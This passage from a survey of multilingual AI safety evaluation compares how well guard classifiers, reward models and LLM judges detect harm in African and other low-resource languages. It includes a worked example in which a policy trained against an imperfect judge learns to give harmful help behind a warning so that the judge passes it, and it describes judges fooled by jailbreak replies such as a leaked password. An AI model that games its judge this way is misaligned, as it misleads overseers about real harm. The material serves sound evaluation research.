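| CultureGuard (8B) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard (8B) | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (671B) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

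The first four are classifiers with fixed harm categories. DynaGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard apply whatever policy the user supplies, and the last two are general language models acting as judges. The low English scores of Llama Guard, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard are weak evidence of how well they handle English, because an answer can break a rule about health advice in Kenya and still be harmless under a classifier's own categories. The drops from left to right are more informative. English-centred classifiers do get worse, as Gaikwad says, but so do the strongest general models, DeepSeek by 18 points.

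Qwen3Guard has one of the largest drops, despite its wide language coverage. Its F1 was 30.3% on African-language conversations when the policy was in English. On a test that is half harmful, F1 equals 2t / (1 + t + f), where t is the share of violations caught and f is the false-alarm rate. An F1 of 30.3% therefore means that t is at most 36%, whatever the false-alarm rate. If the translated test is still about half harmful after filtering, Qwen3Guard missed at least 64% of the violations.

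CultureGuard, a multilingual classifier, seems to fail in the opposite direction. Abdullahi and colleagues report that it misses more violations in English than in the African languages, and they read this as a weakness in its English. But its F1 falls by 20 points when both conversation and policy are in an African language. If it catches more violations there and still scores lower, it must raise many more false alarms. The same formula gives an f of at most 0.31 in English and at least 0.52 in the African languages, where CultureGuard would therefore flag over half of the conversations in which the assistant did nothing wrong.

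The last two columns use the same conversations and differ only in the language of the policy. Translating the policy lowers Llama 3.3's score by eleven points and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard's by almost thirty, but it raises the scores of DynaGuard and Qwen3Guard. This is a reason for developers who use a general model as a judge to keep the rubric in English. Some of the drop may come from bad translation, since the automatic quality score for Igbo before filtering was 92 for conversations and only 43 for policies.

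Error rates also differ between the ten languages. With English policies, the models compared by language misclassified 19% of items in Swahili and 41% in Ewe. With translated policies, they misclassified 24% in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. A single model's error rate in Nyanja is based on only 39 items, so it is uncertain by about 16 points either way, and the order of the weakest languages could easily change.

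*AfriGuard* (October 2026) has a larger test, with 982 to 1,000 prompts in each of Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Grok 3 wrote scenarios set in the relevant country, then two safe and two unsafe English prompts for each scenario. Three people from that country labelled each prompt. Google Translate translated the prompts into the African languages, and native speakers corrected the translations and checked that they kept the original intent.

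The team reports weighted F1, which averages the F1 for spotting unsafe prompts and the F1 for spotting safe ones. On a balanced test, flagging every prompt scores 33 and guessing at random scores 50. Nearly half of the specialised classifiers scored 53.1 or lower in the African languages. ShieldGemma-9B scored 53.1, higher than the 27-billion-parameter version. Closed commercial models generally did well, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points lower in the African languages than on the English versions of the same prompts. The best open model, AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, which its developers had adapted to African languages, scored 90.6.

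*AfriGuard* also reports missed harm and false alarms separately. The Llama Guard models and WildGuard mostly missed harm, while the other specialised classifiers, including PolyGuard and ShieldGemma, leaned towards false alarms. In the worked model, Llama Guard would therefore produce the missed-harm pattern in these languages and ShieldGemma the false-alarm pattern. The kind of error a developer should expect depends on the classifier as well as the language.

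Refusal detectors show a similar weakness. An existing multilingual detector, trained without African languages, scored below 70 F1 on AfriGuard's data, while AfriGuard's own detector scored above 90 in both English and the African languages. The existing detector accepts only short texts, so language may not be the only reason for its low score.

### HaloGuard and the Chinese weather

*HaloGuard 1.0* gives the clearest account of how a classifier learns to raise false alarms in other languages. HaloGuard classifies prompts only and comes in versions with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. In early tests, its developers found that a classifier trained on English missed far more harm in translated prompts than in English ones. They first tried to fix this by translating only the harmful training prompts into other languages.

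All the Chinese text in the classifier's training data was then labelled "unsafe". Because training reinforces any feature that predicts the label, the classifier could learn to predict "unsafe" perfectly from the script, without learning anything about the content. It ended up assigning a probability close to 1 that the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" was unsafe.

To fix this, the developers included both harmful and harmless prompts in every language. For each of the 2,416 narrow harmful topics in their written policy, they generated harmful prompts and harmless counterparts that keep the subject and much of the vocabulary but change the intent. For example, a request for help with arson is paired with one about investigating fires. They then had language models translate both sets into 46 languages, including Swahili, Zulu, Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Somali. Script no longer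 predicts the label, because a harmful Chinese prompt now has a harmless Chinese counterpart on the same subject.

Translation also introduced errors. A translating model sometimes refused to translate harmful text, and one refusal in Swahili got past a check for English refusal phrases and entered the data as a harmless prompt. The developers replaced that check with one that compares meanings across languages. They also had a second model verify that each harmful translation kept the original's intent. In an Amharic trial, the verifier rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks and a manual review had found accurate. The developers switched it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so harmful translations in those languages have no automatic check on intent.

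The finished classifiers still raise many false alarms in some languages:

| Language group | False alarms, 0.8B | Missed harm, 0.8B | False alarms, 4B | Missed harm, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
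| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

*HaloGuard 1.0* compares these false-alarm rates with an English rate of 4.3% and concludes that every other group is much worse. But the 4.3% comes from seven different, English-only test sets, and the English rate in the same table is 22.1%. The smaller model flags harmless Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic-script prompts at almost the same rate as English ones, and flags those in European languages less often. Non-Latin script alone therefore no longer seems to trigger the classifier, but it still flags about two-thirds of harmless prompts in two groups.

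The Indic and Southeast Asian rows may each contain only one language, Hindi and Thai respectively. The developers describe the table as an internal evaluation and treat PolyGuardPrompts as a separate test, though they note that the smaller model's average F1 is 86.1 on both. The larger model's average is also the same on both, at 88.0. Weighting each row by the number of its languages in PolyGuardPrompts (English, three East Asian languages, Arabic, ten European languages, Hindi and Thai) reproduces the published average F1 and false-alarm rate for both models. The two evaluations are therefore probably the same. That would also explain why the table has no African row, although African languages make up 8.4% of the training data. The fix has no published test in the languages with the least text.

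The developers attribute the remaining false alarms to limited training data, because only 28.7% of the Indic training prompts and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian ones are harmful, compared with 45.4% in English. Their own figures don't support this, since the harmful share is even lower for the East Asian (25.4%), European (26.7%) and Arabic-script (27.7%) groups, which have far fewer false alarms. A shortage of harmful examples would also normally make a classifier flag fewer prompts. The cause could be the quality of the Hindi and Thai translations or how well the base model understands the two languages, but the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

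HaloGuard classifies prompts, so it could not score answers during training. But an answer classifier with the Hindi error rates (t = 0.94, f = 0.685) would be hard to train with, because the penalty k in the worked model would have to be between 1.06 and 1.46 for the policy to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. With the English rates from the same table, any k between about 1 and 4.5 would work.

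### Harmful and harmless texts that share the same words

A system can pass many of these tests partly by spotting alarming words. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) used public test suites in 11 languages, with cases designed to prevent this, to test five open systems ranging from a keyword list to two current multilingual classifiers. Some cases come in pairs that share a slur or swear word, with one text attacking people and the other using the word affectionately or for emphasis.

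The measure for each system was the probability that it scores a harmful case higher than a harmless one, which doesn't depend on any cutoff. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, this was reliably lower than the accuracy of an individual native speaker on the same cases, averaged over harmful and harmless ones. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew with capability. One system raised the most false alarms and missed the most harm in the same language. A badly placed cutoff alone can't explain this, because moving a cutoff reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

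Sabadin and colleagues also found that if a study reports only false alarms, the language a system classifies least accurately can look like the one it treats most fairly. A classifier that never flags Yoruba text has no false alarms in Yoruba. Their material is mostly about abuse directed at people, so the results may not fully apply to harmful requests, such as a request for bomb instructions.

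Earlier studies of toxic language found similar problems. Sabadin and colleagues report that RTP-LX, a test in 28 languages, showed that language models used as evaluators struggle with harm that depends on context, such as microaggressions. A 2024 study by Yang and colleagues found existing classifiers ineffective on toxic text in many languages. Both studies mostly concern older systems. HaloGuard's developers left RTP-LX out of their evaluation because their classifier looks for harmful requests, and insults are not requests. A low score on RTP-LX may therefore reflect a different definition of harm, even in a language the classifier handles well.

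### Reward models

Tests of reward models use pairs of answers. *M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translates the English benchmark RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate and removes items that translated badly. The safety part has 736 pairs per language. In some, the better answer refuses a harmful request. In about a third of the English safety pairs, the prompt only sounds dangerous and the better answer helps. A model that always preferred refusals would score about 66% on the safety part.

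Gureja and colleagues tested model judges, conventional reward models, and policies trained with direct preference optimisation, which rank responses by their own probabilities. The table's accuracy figures for each language cover all the benchmark's general categories (chat, safety and reasoning). The last column gives the change in safety accuracy from English to the average of the other languages.

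| Scorer | Type | Average accuracy | Weakest language | Strongest language | Change in safety accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Judge | 83.5 | Persian, 81.9 | French, 85.2 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Judge | 76.6 | Korean, 74.3 | Dutch and Portuguese, 77.8 | −4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Judge | 75.5 | Korean, 73.2 | French, 77.6 | −8.5 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model | 76.2 | Hebrew, 64.0 | Spanish, 79.8 | −3.4 |
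| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | Reward model | 70.5 | Greek, 60.5 | Portuguese, 75.5 | −11.7 |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | Policy's probabilities | 68.1 | Persian, 57.5 | German, 73.6 | −11.5 |

Judges lost an average of 3 points outside English, while the other two types of scorer each lost more than 8. Judges' accuracy also varied much less between languages. GPT-4 Turbo's varied by about 3 points, while the Tülu policy's varied by 16 and was close to chance in Persian, Hindi and Hebrew. This may be because conventional reward models are trained mostly on English comparisons, whereas judges rely on general knowledge of the language.

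The safety column merges the two kinds of pair, so it could hide a shift towards refusals in one language. Llama 3 70B, another judge in the test, scored 2.9 points higher on safety outside English than in English. It may have judged the translated pairs better, or only changed how often it prefers refusals.

No African language appears in the benchmark, and even the weakest languages in the table, such as Persian, Greek and Hebrew, have far more digital text than Ewe or Wolof. The results, which come from 2024 scorers, are therefore an optimistic guide to languages like Swahili.

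### Which explanations the tests support

The most common explanation for these failures is that the underlying model learned from too little text in the language. Abdullahi and colleagues explain the errors in Ewe this way, and the explanation fits the results in Swahili, the best-resourced language in their set. It also fits AfriqueQwen3.5's strong score on AfriGuard, though there is no control model that differs only in African training text. A larger model doesn't make up for the shortage. With African conversations and policies, gpt-oss scored 64.6 with 120 billion parameters and 75.4 with 20 billion.

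Bansal and Mishra ran the best experiment on labelled data. They trained otherwise identical classifiers, each on translations into a single language, and tested them on 15 Indic languages. The classifier trained on Hindi averaged 85.6, compared with 84.8 for Kannada and 78.0 for Sindhi. Labelled data in the target language made little difference. On Sindhi, the Sindhi classifier scored 85.6 and the Hindi one 86.1, and training on Assamese added only 0.7 points on Assamese. This suggests that most of the skill came from XLM-R's earlier training on unlabelled text. However, all six test sets were translations, and half of them contained only harmful requests, so the comparison would miss most differences in false alarms.

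Bansal and Mishra also suggest that tokenisation matters. XLM-R's tokeniser breaks Icelandic words into many fragments, and Icelandic has the lowest average in their table. They add that languages in Latin script perform well more consistently. But in the larger model, the six Latin-script languages average 84.9 and the other five 84.6. No experiment changes only the tokeniser, so the claim that tokenisation explains Icelandic's low score is a guess based on one language.

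Gureja and colleagues report that reward models become more accurate when the test uses better translations. Some of the apparent loss of accuracy outside English therefore comes from poor translation of the test, and would not occur on fluent native text.

One-sided training data is the explanation with the most convincing mechanism, based on the HaloGuard case, but the main text of *HaloGuard 1.0* gives no error rates for the early version to compare with the final ones, so the size of the effect is unknown. In one build with the opposite imbalance, where harmless translations had grown to about two-thirds of the data, the classifier caught less harm in English. This is evidence that the mix of data in some languages can change a scorer's behaviour in another.

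### From a test set to a training run

A classifier trained on machine translations may do better on a translated test than on real users' writing, because the training and test data share patterns from the translation. The strongest results for classifiers built for African languages have this problem. *AfriGuard*'s fine-tuning raised the weighted F1 of Tiny Aya Earth, a small model, from 75.5 to 86.8 in the African languages, but Grok 3 and Google Translate produced both the training and test prompts.

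Quality filters can also make a test easier. Abdullahi and colleagues kept only the items whose translations passed an automatic quality threshold, which four native speakers had helped to set on 20 items each. This cut the Igbo test from 388 items to 98 and the Nyanja test from 144 to 39, and it removed an eleventh language, Tumbuka. The remaining texts are ones that machines translate well, and models probably read them well too.

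The labels can be wrong in English too, and translated versions of the tests keep the same labels. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of their classifier's apparent errors on English tests. They judged that 77% of the supposed misses were not harmful, such as a request for a joke about men, but that only 3% of the false alarms were labelling mistakes. Correcting the labels on the misses lowers the smaller model's missed-harm rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. The corrected figure is generous because the developers were applying their own policy to their own product.

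Most of the classifier results here also concern prompts, whereas a reward has to score answers. The conversations in *UbuntuGuard* come closest, but strong models wrote them in English, and only the clean translations remain. HaloGuard's developers found repeated words in 27% of one provider's Yoruba translations and discarded the broken ones, which was sensible for training data, but the scorer in a training run would have to score such text. To measure t and f for such a run, a developer would need to sample the policy's own Yoruba answers, including the broken ones, and have Yoruba speakers label them.

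## Human checks of model judges' safety verdicts

Speakers of a language can also check a scorer by relabelling answers it has already scored. These audits are much smaller than labelled test sets, but they use answers that models wrote, including clumsy and off-topic ones. Most audits have tested model judges, and their results vary widely. In twelve South Asian languages, a judge agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other, but agreement was much weaker in six African languages. Much of the difference seems to come from what each study counted.

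### The joint test led by Singapore

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Singapore's AI safety institute led with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The full set has 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. The teams produced over 6,000 new translations into nine languages besides English. Two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered the prompts. A third model, which the report doesn't name, judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Speakers of each language then checked its verdicts.

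| Language | Answers on which judge and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less each |

This order doesn't follow the amount of text available in each language. Japanese has far more digital text than Swahili, yet its disagreement rate is at least three times as high. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief, cites the gaps in Japanese and Telugu as evidence that automated judges can disagree with experts. But the joint test had no category for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, the brief's main subject alongside cyberattacks.

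The percentages are hard to compare between languages, partly because the prompts differed. Jailbreaking caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where the teams tested it, but the Cantonese and Farsi sets left it out. The Cantonese set also had only 148 prompts.

The answers were also often in a different language from the prompt. In the Japanese test, 62% of outputs for the MLCommons prompts (400 of the 699) were in English. One model answered over 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and one answered half of the Cantonese prompts in English and most of the rest in Mandarin. The Telugu figure therefore partly measures how the judge handles English answers to Telugu questions.

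It is also unclear which disagreements the percentages include. The French team reports that the judge and the people checking it agreed on acceptability in 97% of cases and disagreed about refusals in 8% of cases outside the jailbreaking set. The French team's 8.3% therefore probably includes disagreements about refusals, which matter less than missed harm.

### Half of the harm missed in Japanese

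The Japanese team published the full counts for the 400 MLCommons prompts, with one answer from each model. Added together, they are:

| | People: refusal | People: acceptable, not a refusal | People: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: refusal | 217 | 0 | 0 | 217 |
| Judge: acceptable, not a refusal | 159 | 313 | 59 | 531 |
| Judge: unacceptable | 0 | 0 | 52 | 52 |
| Total | 376 | 313 | 111 | 800 |

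The judge caught 52 of the 111 unacceptable answers (47%) and raised no false alarms on the other 689. On acceptability alone, it agreed with people on 741 of the 800 answers (93%), with a kappa of 0.60. Both agreement figures look respectable because most answers were acceptable and the judge passed all of those. An audit that reported only agreement would not show that the judge missed more than half of the unacceptable answers.

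These error rates are the inputs to the worked model, with t = 0.47 and f close to 0. With a penalty of k = 2, a harmful answer would earn 1 − 0.94 = 0.06 on average. A refusal earns 0, so the reward would slightly favour harmful answers.

The judge also failed to recognise 159 of the 376 refusals, or 42%, which gives refusals an average reward of 0.42 if the reward depends on detecting them. With β = 0.5 and a policy that starts by refusing half of all requests, the trained policy would then refuse 67% of harmful requests and 24% of harmless ones. If the judge recognised every refusal, it would refuse 47% and 12%, respectively.

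The true error rates could be higher. The Japanese annotators could see which model had written each answer and what the judge had decided, which may have biased their labels towards the judge's. Korean reviewers reported that the judge's output sometimes led them to reconsider. Four of them often disagreed with each other, and some changed their own labels on a second reading. In Farsi and Telugu, a single person did all the labelling.

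### What the judge got wrong

The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. In one case, the prompt asked how to run a deepfake advertising campaign using a brand's spokesperson without permission. A model answered the Telugu version in English, with step-by-step instructions and a short section on ethics at the end. The judge accepted the answer because it discussed ethics. This error has little to do with the judge's knowledge of Telugu, and the same pattern appeared in English, most often on privacy questions.

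Other errors depend more on the language. The Farsi annotator found that the judge recognised refusals only when they came at the start of an answer. In Farsi, models often gave an explanation first and declined later, or offered a legal alternative without declining outright. The annotator suggests that a blunt refusal may seem impolite in Farsi-speaking communities. The judge also missed local details, passing a Farsi answer that refused to reveal defence secrets but ended by recommending messaging apps popular with Farsi speakers for sharing such information.

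The Kenyan team found that the judge labelled significantly more answers as refusals than people did overall, but it also labelled a Swahili answer that began "Samahani, siwezi..." ("Sorry, I can't...") as not a refusal. The team also describes safe answers that the judge marked as unsafe. These errors are hard to reconcile with a disagreement rate of 5% or less in Swahili, but the rate may leave out some refusal disputes, or the examples may be rare.

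For the jailbreaking prompts, the judge instead answered one target question about each reply, such as whether it revealed a password. The judge often answered too literally. A French reply declined to reveal the password but added that it was "not Delta012", which was the password, and the judge recorded the secret as safe. In Malay, where the target was the word "backpropagation", the judge passed a reply that described related ideas without using the word.

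The human annotators didn't always apply the same rules either. The Cantonese annotator accepted an answer that explained how to make fake videos of a public figure, because it came with a warning and the annotator thought the guidelines allowed this. Annotators for other languages rejected answers of this kind. Some differences between languages in the table may therefore come from differences between annotators.

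### Twelve South Asian languages

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, report much closer agreement. They wrote 500 English prompts about caste, religion, politics, health and other subjects, and native speakers translated them into twelve languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Odia and Nepali. Ten models produced 60,000 answers, which GPT-4o labelled as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Eighteen bilingual annotators relabelled 3,000 of the answers. The average kappa between GPT-4o and the annotators was about 0.64, compared with 0.67 between annotators.

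Kappa ranged from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi. Each language had about 250 audited answers, so each figure is uncertain by roughly 0.08 either way. Kappa is probably higher in Hindi than in Nepali, but the ranking of the languages in between is unreliable.

The type of harm affected agreement at least as much as the language did. Agreement was highest for harmful instructions (0.71) and health misinformation (0.70). It was lower for political manipulation and for caste and gender discrimination (both 0.61), and for conspiracy theories (0.59), and lowest for deliberately ambiguous prompts (0.56). Checking a judge only on requests for illegal instructions would probably overstate its reliability on caste or politics.

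Pattnayak and Chowdhuri argue that many disagreements are borderline. When they gave partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe", overall kappa rose to 0.67 and kappa for conspiracy theories rose from 0.59 to 0.71. But when a judge's verdict is used as a reward, the difference between "ambiguous" and "unsafe" may decide whether the policy is penalized.

The label definitions also overlap. Under the judge's instructions, a safe answer may contain "an appropriate refusal", but a clear refusal has its own label. An answer that politely declines to explain how to burn down a house fits both labels. Factually incorrect answers also count as unsafe, so an innocent mistake about a festival could get the same label as a call for violence. The human raters, but not the judge, were told to choose "unsafe" when an answer seemed 60/40 unsafe. Some of the disagreement may come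 from these rules rather than the judge's grasp of the languages.

A separate check of 400 answers found that GPT-4o had labelled 33 unsafe answers safe (8.25% of the sample) and 15 harmless ones unsafe (3.8%). The 8.25% understates the share of unsafe answers missed, because it is a share of all 400 answers. Across the whole study, GPT-4o labelled 18.7% of answers unsafe. At that rate, it would have flagged about 75 answers in this sample, 60 of them correctly, and the sample would contain about 93 unsafe answers. It would then have missed about 35% of the unsafe answers and flagged about 5% of the harmless ones. With these error rates, the worked model needs a penalty above 1.6 for refusing harmful requests to earn more reward than answering them, so the usual k = 2 would just be enough. The Japanese judge would need a penalty above 2.1.

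### Six African languages

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked model judges on 1,500 answers in Amharic, Chichewa (also called Nyanja), Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba. Five models answered the same 50 harmful prompts in each language. Three native speakers independently labelled every answer as "jailbroken" (it substantially does what the harmful prompt asks), "refused" or "deflected" (neither). The table shows how often each judge matched the majority label.

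| Language | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 79.8% | 75.3% | 72.0% |
| Hausa | 69.5% | 75.7% | 73.6% |
| Chichewa | 66.1% | 71.2% | 67.6% |
| Yoruba | 60.6% | 67.3% | 69.0% |
| Igbo | 57.8% | 64.7% | 67.1% |
| Amharic | 57.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% |
| All six | 65.1% | 69.5% | 68.2% |

These figures overstate GPT-4.1's reliability as a judge. Across the whole benchmark, it labelled 66% of the five models' answers to harmful prompts in these languages as refusals. If people found a similar share of refusals in the sample, a judge that labelled every answer "refused" would agree with them about as often as GPT-4.1 did. If people also used the other two labels in the same proportions as GPT-4.1, its kappa would be about 0.31, roughly half of GPT-4o's 0.64 in *IndicSafe*. A more even mix of human labels would give a higher kappa, but probably still one well below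 0.64.

Akinode and colleagues conclude that judges are less reliable in languages with fewer resources, and GPT-4.1's figures support this among the languages in Latin script. They suggest that judges do worst in Amharic because tokenisers split its script, Ge'ez, into many small pieces. Amharic is the only language in the set with a non-Latin script, so the audit can't separate the effect of the script from that of the language's other features. The pattern is also weaker in the newer judges. Claude Opus 5 did slightly better in Hausa than in Swahili, and its figures for five of the six languages are within seven points of each other.

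Gemini 3.5 scored only about four points higher than GPT-4.1 overall, and both newer judges did worse than GPT-4.1 in Swahili. With at most 250 answers per language, each percentage is uncertain by about six points either way, so many of the differences between judges could be due to chance. However, all three judges scored lowest in Amharic, so a developer probably couldn't fix the problem there just by changing the judge.

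The audit also dropped answers to which the three annotators gave three different labels. This is a sensible way to get a clean reference, but it removes some of the hardest answers, which a reward also has to score during training.

### Why the agreement figures differ

Finer labels lower agreement even when the judge and the answers stay the same. In the Japanese counts, the judge agrees with people 93% of the time on whether an answer is acceptable. When it must also separate refusals from other acceptable answers, agreement falls to 73% and kappa from 0.60 to 0.55. The 65% for GPT-4.1 in the African languages comes from three labels, so the 73% is the figure to compare it with. *IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026), a test in four Indian languages, uses a coarser scheme that counts an answer as harmful only if Gemini 2.5 Flash rates it 4 or 5.

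The models that wrote the answers matter as well. GPT-4.1's agreement with people rises steadily with how often each model refused:

| Model that wrote the answers | Refusals in African languages, whole benchmark | GPT-4.1's agreement with people, audited sample |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 45.8% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o | 60.7% | 60.4% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 61.1% | 62.2% |
| Grok-4 | 78.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.1% | 71.9% |

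Plain refusals are probably easy to recognise, so a judge looks accurate when the model it grades refuses most requests. GPT-4.1 itself produced the refusal rates, so the two columns aren't independent, and there are only five models. But the pattern suggests that auditing a judge on a cautious model's answers will overstate the judge's accuracy early in safety training, when a policy still answers many harmful requests.

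The mix of prompts has a similar effect. A quarter of the *IndicSafe* prompts are harmless questions, such as one about the capital of Kerala, whereas Akinode and colleagues audited only answers to harmful prompts. Some annotators in the joint test also saw the judge's verdict, while those in *TukaBench* labelled independently. Each study used a different judge, so comparing the studies can't separate the effect of the judge from that of the language. The best evidence that the judge alone doesn't explain the gap comes from *TukaBench*, which compared three judges on identical answers. Agreement was below 70% for all three, while the kappa of 0.64 on four labels in *IndicSafe* corresponds to roughly 76% raw agreement.

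### Answers that neither refuse nor comply

The label for everything else has a large effect on the results. In *TukaBench*, 6.1% of answers to English prompts were "deflected", averaged over 16 models, compared with 20.1% for the African languages. The share of "jailbroken" answers barely changed, from 15.8% to 17.2%. These are GPT-4.1's labels, with all the errors above. The harmful-answer rate depends on what a researcher does with the deflected answers:

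| Treatment of deflected answers | English | African languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as safe | 15.8% | 17.2% | 1.4 points |
| Left out | 16.8% | 21.5% | 4.7 points |
| Counted as unsafe | 21.9% | 37.3% | 15.4 points |

With the same labels on the same answers, the gap between English and the African languages can be negligible or large, depending on whether deflections count as safe or are left out. For a single model, this choice can reverse the result. GPT-3.5, an old model, deflected 44.1% of the African-language prompts. If deflections count as safe, its harmful-answer rate is slightly lower in the African languages than in English (38.1% against 39.9%). If they are left out, it is much higher (68.2% against 41.5%).

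Counting deflected answers as safe measures how often a user gets harmful help. Leaving them out estimates how often the model complies when it engages with the request, which comes closer to measuring its safety training. But the remaining prompts are the ones the model understood, and they may be easier or more harmful than the rest. Counting deflected answers as unsafe measures how often the model doesn't refuse, and it penalizes a model for failing to understand.

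A deflected answer may not always mean the model failed to understand the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the English prompts, and a strong model presumably understood nearly all of them. Some of these answers may be deliberate, such as a reply that ignores the harmful part and discusses a legal alternative. The joint test found this kind of implicit refusal in Farsi and Cantonese and generally treated it as acceptable. When one label covers both implicit refusals and garbled text, it can't be used to tell whether a model answering in Amharic is avoiding harm or failing to understand. The difference matters for training because a developer would want to reward only the implicit refusals.

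The other audits sorted such answers differently. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri told annotators to label nonsensical answers "ambiguous", along with hedged or partial refusals. For one model, 53.8% of answers in Odia were "ambiguous". The joint test required acceptable answers to be relevant as well as safe, but the Telugu annotator marked many answers as harmless because they were irrelevant to the question. The teams added a "not applicable" label during the exercise, and Vij and colleagues recommend separate labels for invented facts, off-topic answers, gibberish and mixed languages.

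How a judge treats these answers can change how safe a model appears, even if the judge makes no errors in recognising harm. Developers should check how many answers each judge places in the third category before comparing the judges' harmful-answer rates.

### Translating answers before judging

A developer could translate every answer into English before it is judged, so that the judge works in its strongest language. In *UbuntuGuard*, DeepSeek's F1 was about 15 points lower on the African-language conversations than on the English originals, so a perfect translator could recover up to about 15 points. A real translator would recover less, because those conversations began as fluent English, while a model's own Yoruba answers may not be fluent.

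Translation can also hide the problem. The annotators found one Telugu answer in the joint test incomprehensible, but their estimated translation reads like a muddled but mostly grammatical biography of a film star. A judge that saw only the English could not tell that the original was incomprehensible to a Telugu speaker, so it might well fail to label the answer as unusable text.

Small shifts in wording can also change the verdict. In the joint test, an English prompt about forging someone's handwriting became a Malay prompt about copying it, because the translator chose the neutral verb *menyalin*. The same shift in an answer could make harmful instructions look innocent. Some translation tools also refuse harmful text. Akinode and colleagues translated their prompts into Yoruba with an open model because commercial language models often refused the sensitive ones and Google Translate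 doesn't reliably keep the language's accent marks.

Translation wouldn't remove the most common error in the joint test. An answer that gives a warning and then complies has the same structure in English, and the judge passed the Telugu deepfake answer although it was already in English. Translation is more likely to help when the judge can't read the answer, which may partly explain the low agreement in Amharic. The best choice may therefore differ by language. A developer could test this by having people label a few hundred answers in each language, then running the judge on both the originals and the translations. Vij and colleagues similarly recommend testing judges with different models, wordings and prompt languages for each dataset.

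### Answers optimised against the judge

All of these audits used answers from finished models that had not been trained against the judge being audited. During training, a policy can move towards answers that the judge wrongly passes, so the judge's agreement with people can fall even though the judge hasn't changed.

Answers that comply after a warning show how this might happen. Suppose a policy refuses 60% of harmful requests, complies openly with 36%, and complies after a warning with 4%. The judge flags all the open compliance and passes all the answers with a warning, so it agrees with people on 96% of answers, which would be an excellent audit result. In the worked model with k = 2 and β = 0.5, open compliance earns −1, refusal earns 0 and compliance after a warning earns 1. After training, the policy refuses 64% of requests, complies openly with 5% and complies after a warning with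 31%. By the judge's verdicts, harmful answers would have fallen from 36% to 5%, while the true share would have fallen only from 40% to 36%. The judge's agreement with people would have dropped to 69%.

These numbers are invented, and the real shift may be much smaller, as it was in Lee and colleagues' English runs. But their judge was probably more accurate in English than the joint test's judge was in Japanese, and a less accurate judge leaves more errors for the policy to exploit.

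Akinode and colleagues also ran an automated attack that kept altering a prompt until GPT-4.1 labelled the answer "jailbroken". A search like this collects the judge's false alarms as well as harmful answers. If the judge had an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless answer, 20 harmless answers would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. The agreement figures in the table above come from unaltered prompts, so they don't show how accurate the labels were after the search.

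In both cases, people would need to label answers from the process that the judge scored. For a training run, they would need to sample new answers as training proceeds and include many with high rewards, because the policy is learning to produce those. Even a few hundred carefully collected labels from before the run only measure the judge on answers that the policy may no longer write by the end.

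## Training experiments with safety rewards in several languages

Test sets and audits measure a scorer's errors, but only a training experiment can show how those errors affect a policy. Few researchers have run such experiments in several languages, and most of them trained the policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers, with no separate scorer. *The Language Barrier* did use a reward model, which performed at chance in low-resource languages, but the gap in harmful answers between languages had already appeared before the reward model was used.

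### A reward model at chance in five languages

The researchers, most of them at Johns Hopkins University, started from LLaMA-2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta with seven billion parameters and no assistant training. They took HH-RLHF, a public English dataset in which people had marked the better of two answers, and translated it with an open translation model, NLLB-1.3B. Their high-resource languages were English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French. Their low-resource languages were Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu. Training then had three stages:

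1. They fine-tuned the model on harmful prompts paired with ethical answers, mixing all ten languages.
2. They trained one reward model on the translated comparisons, again in all ten languages.
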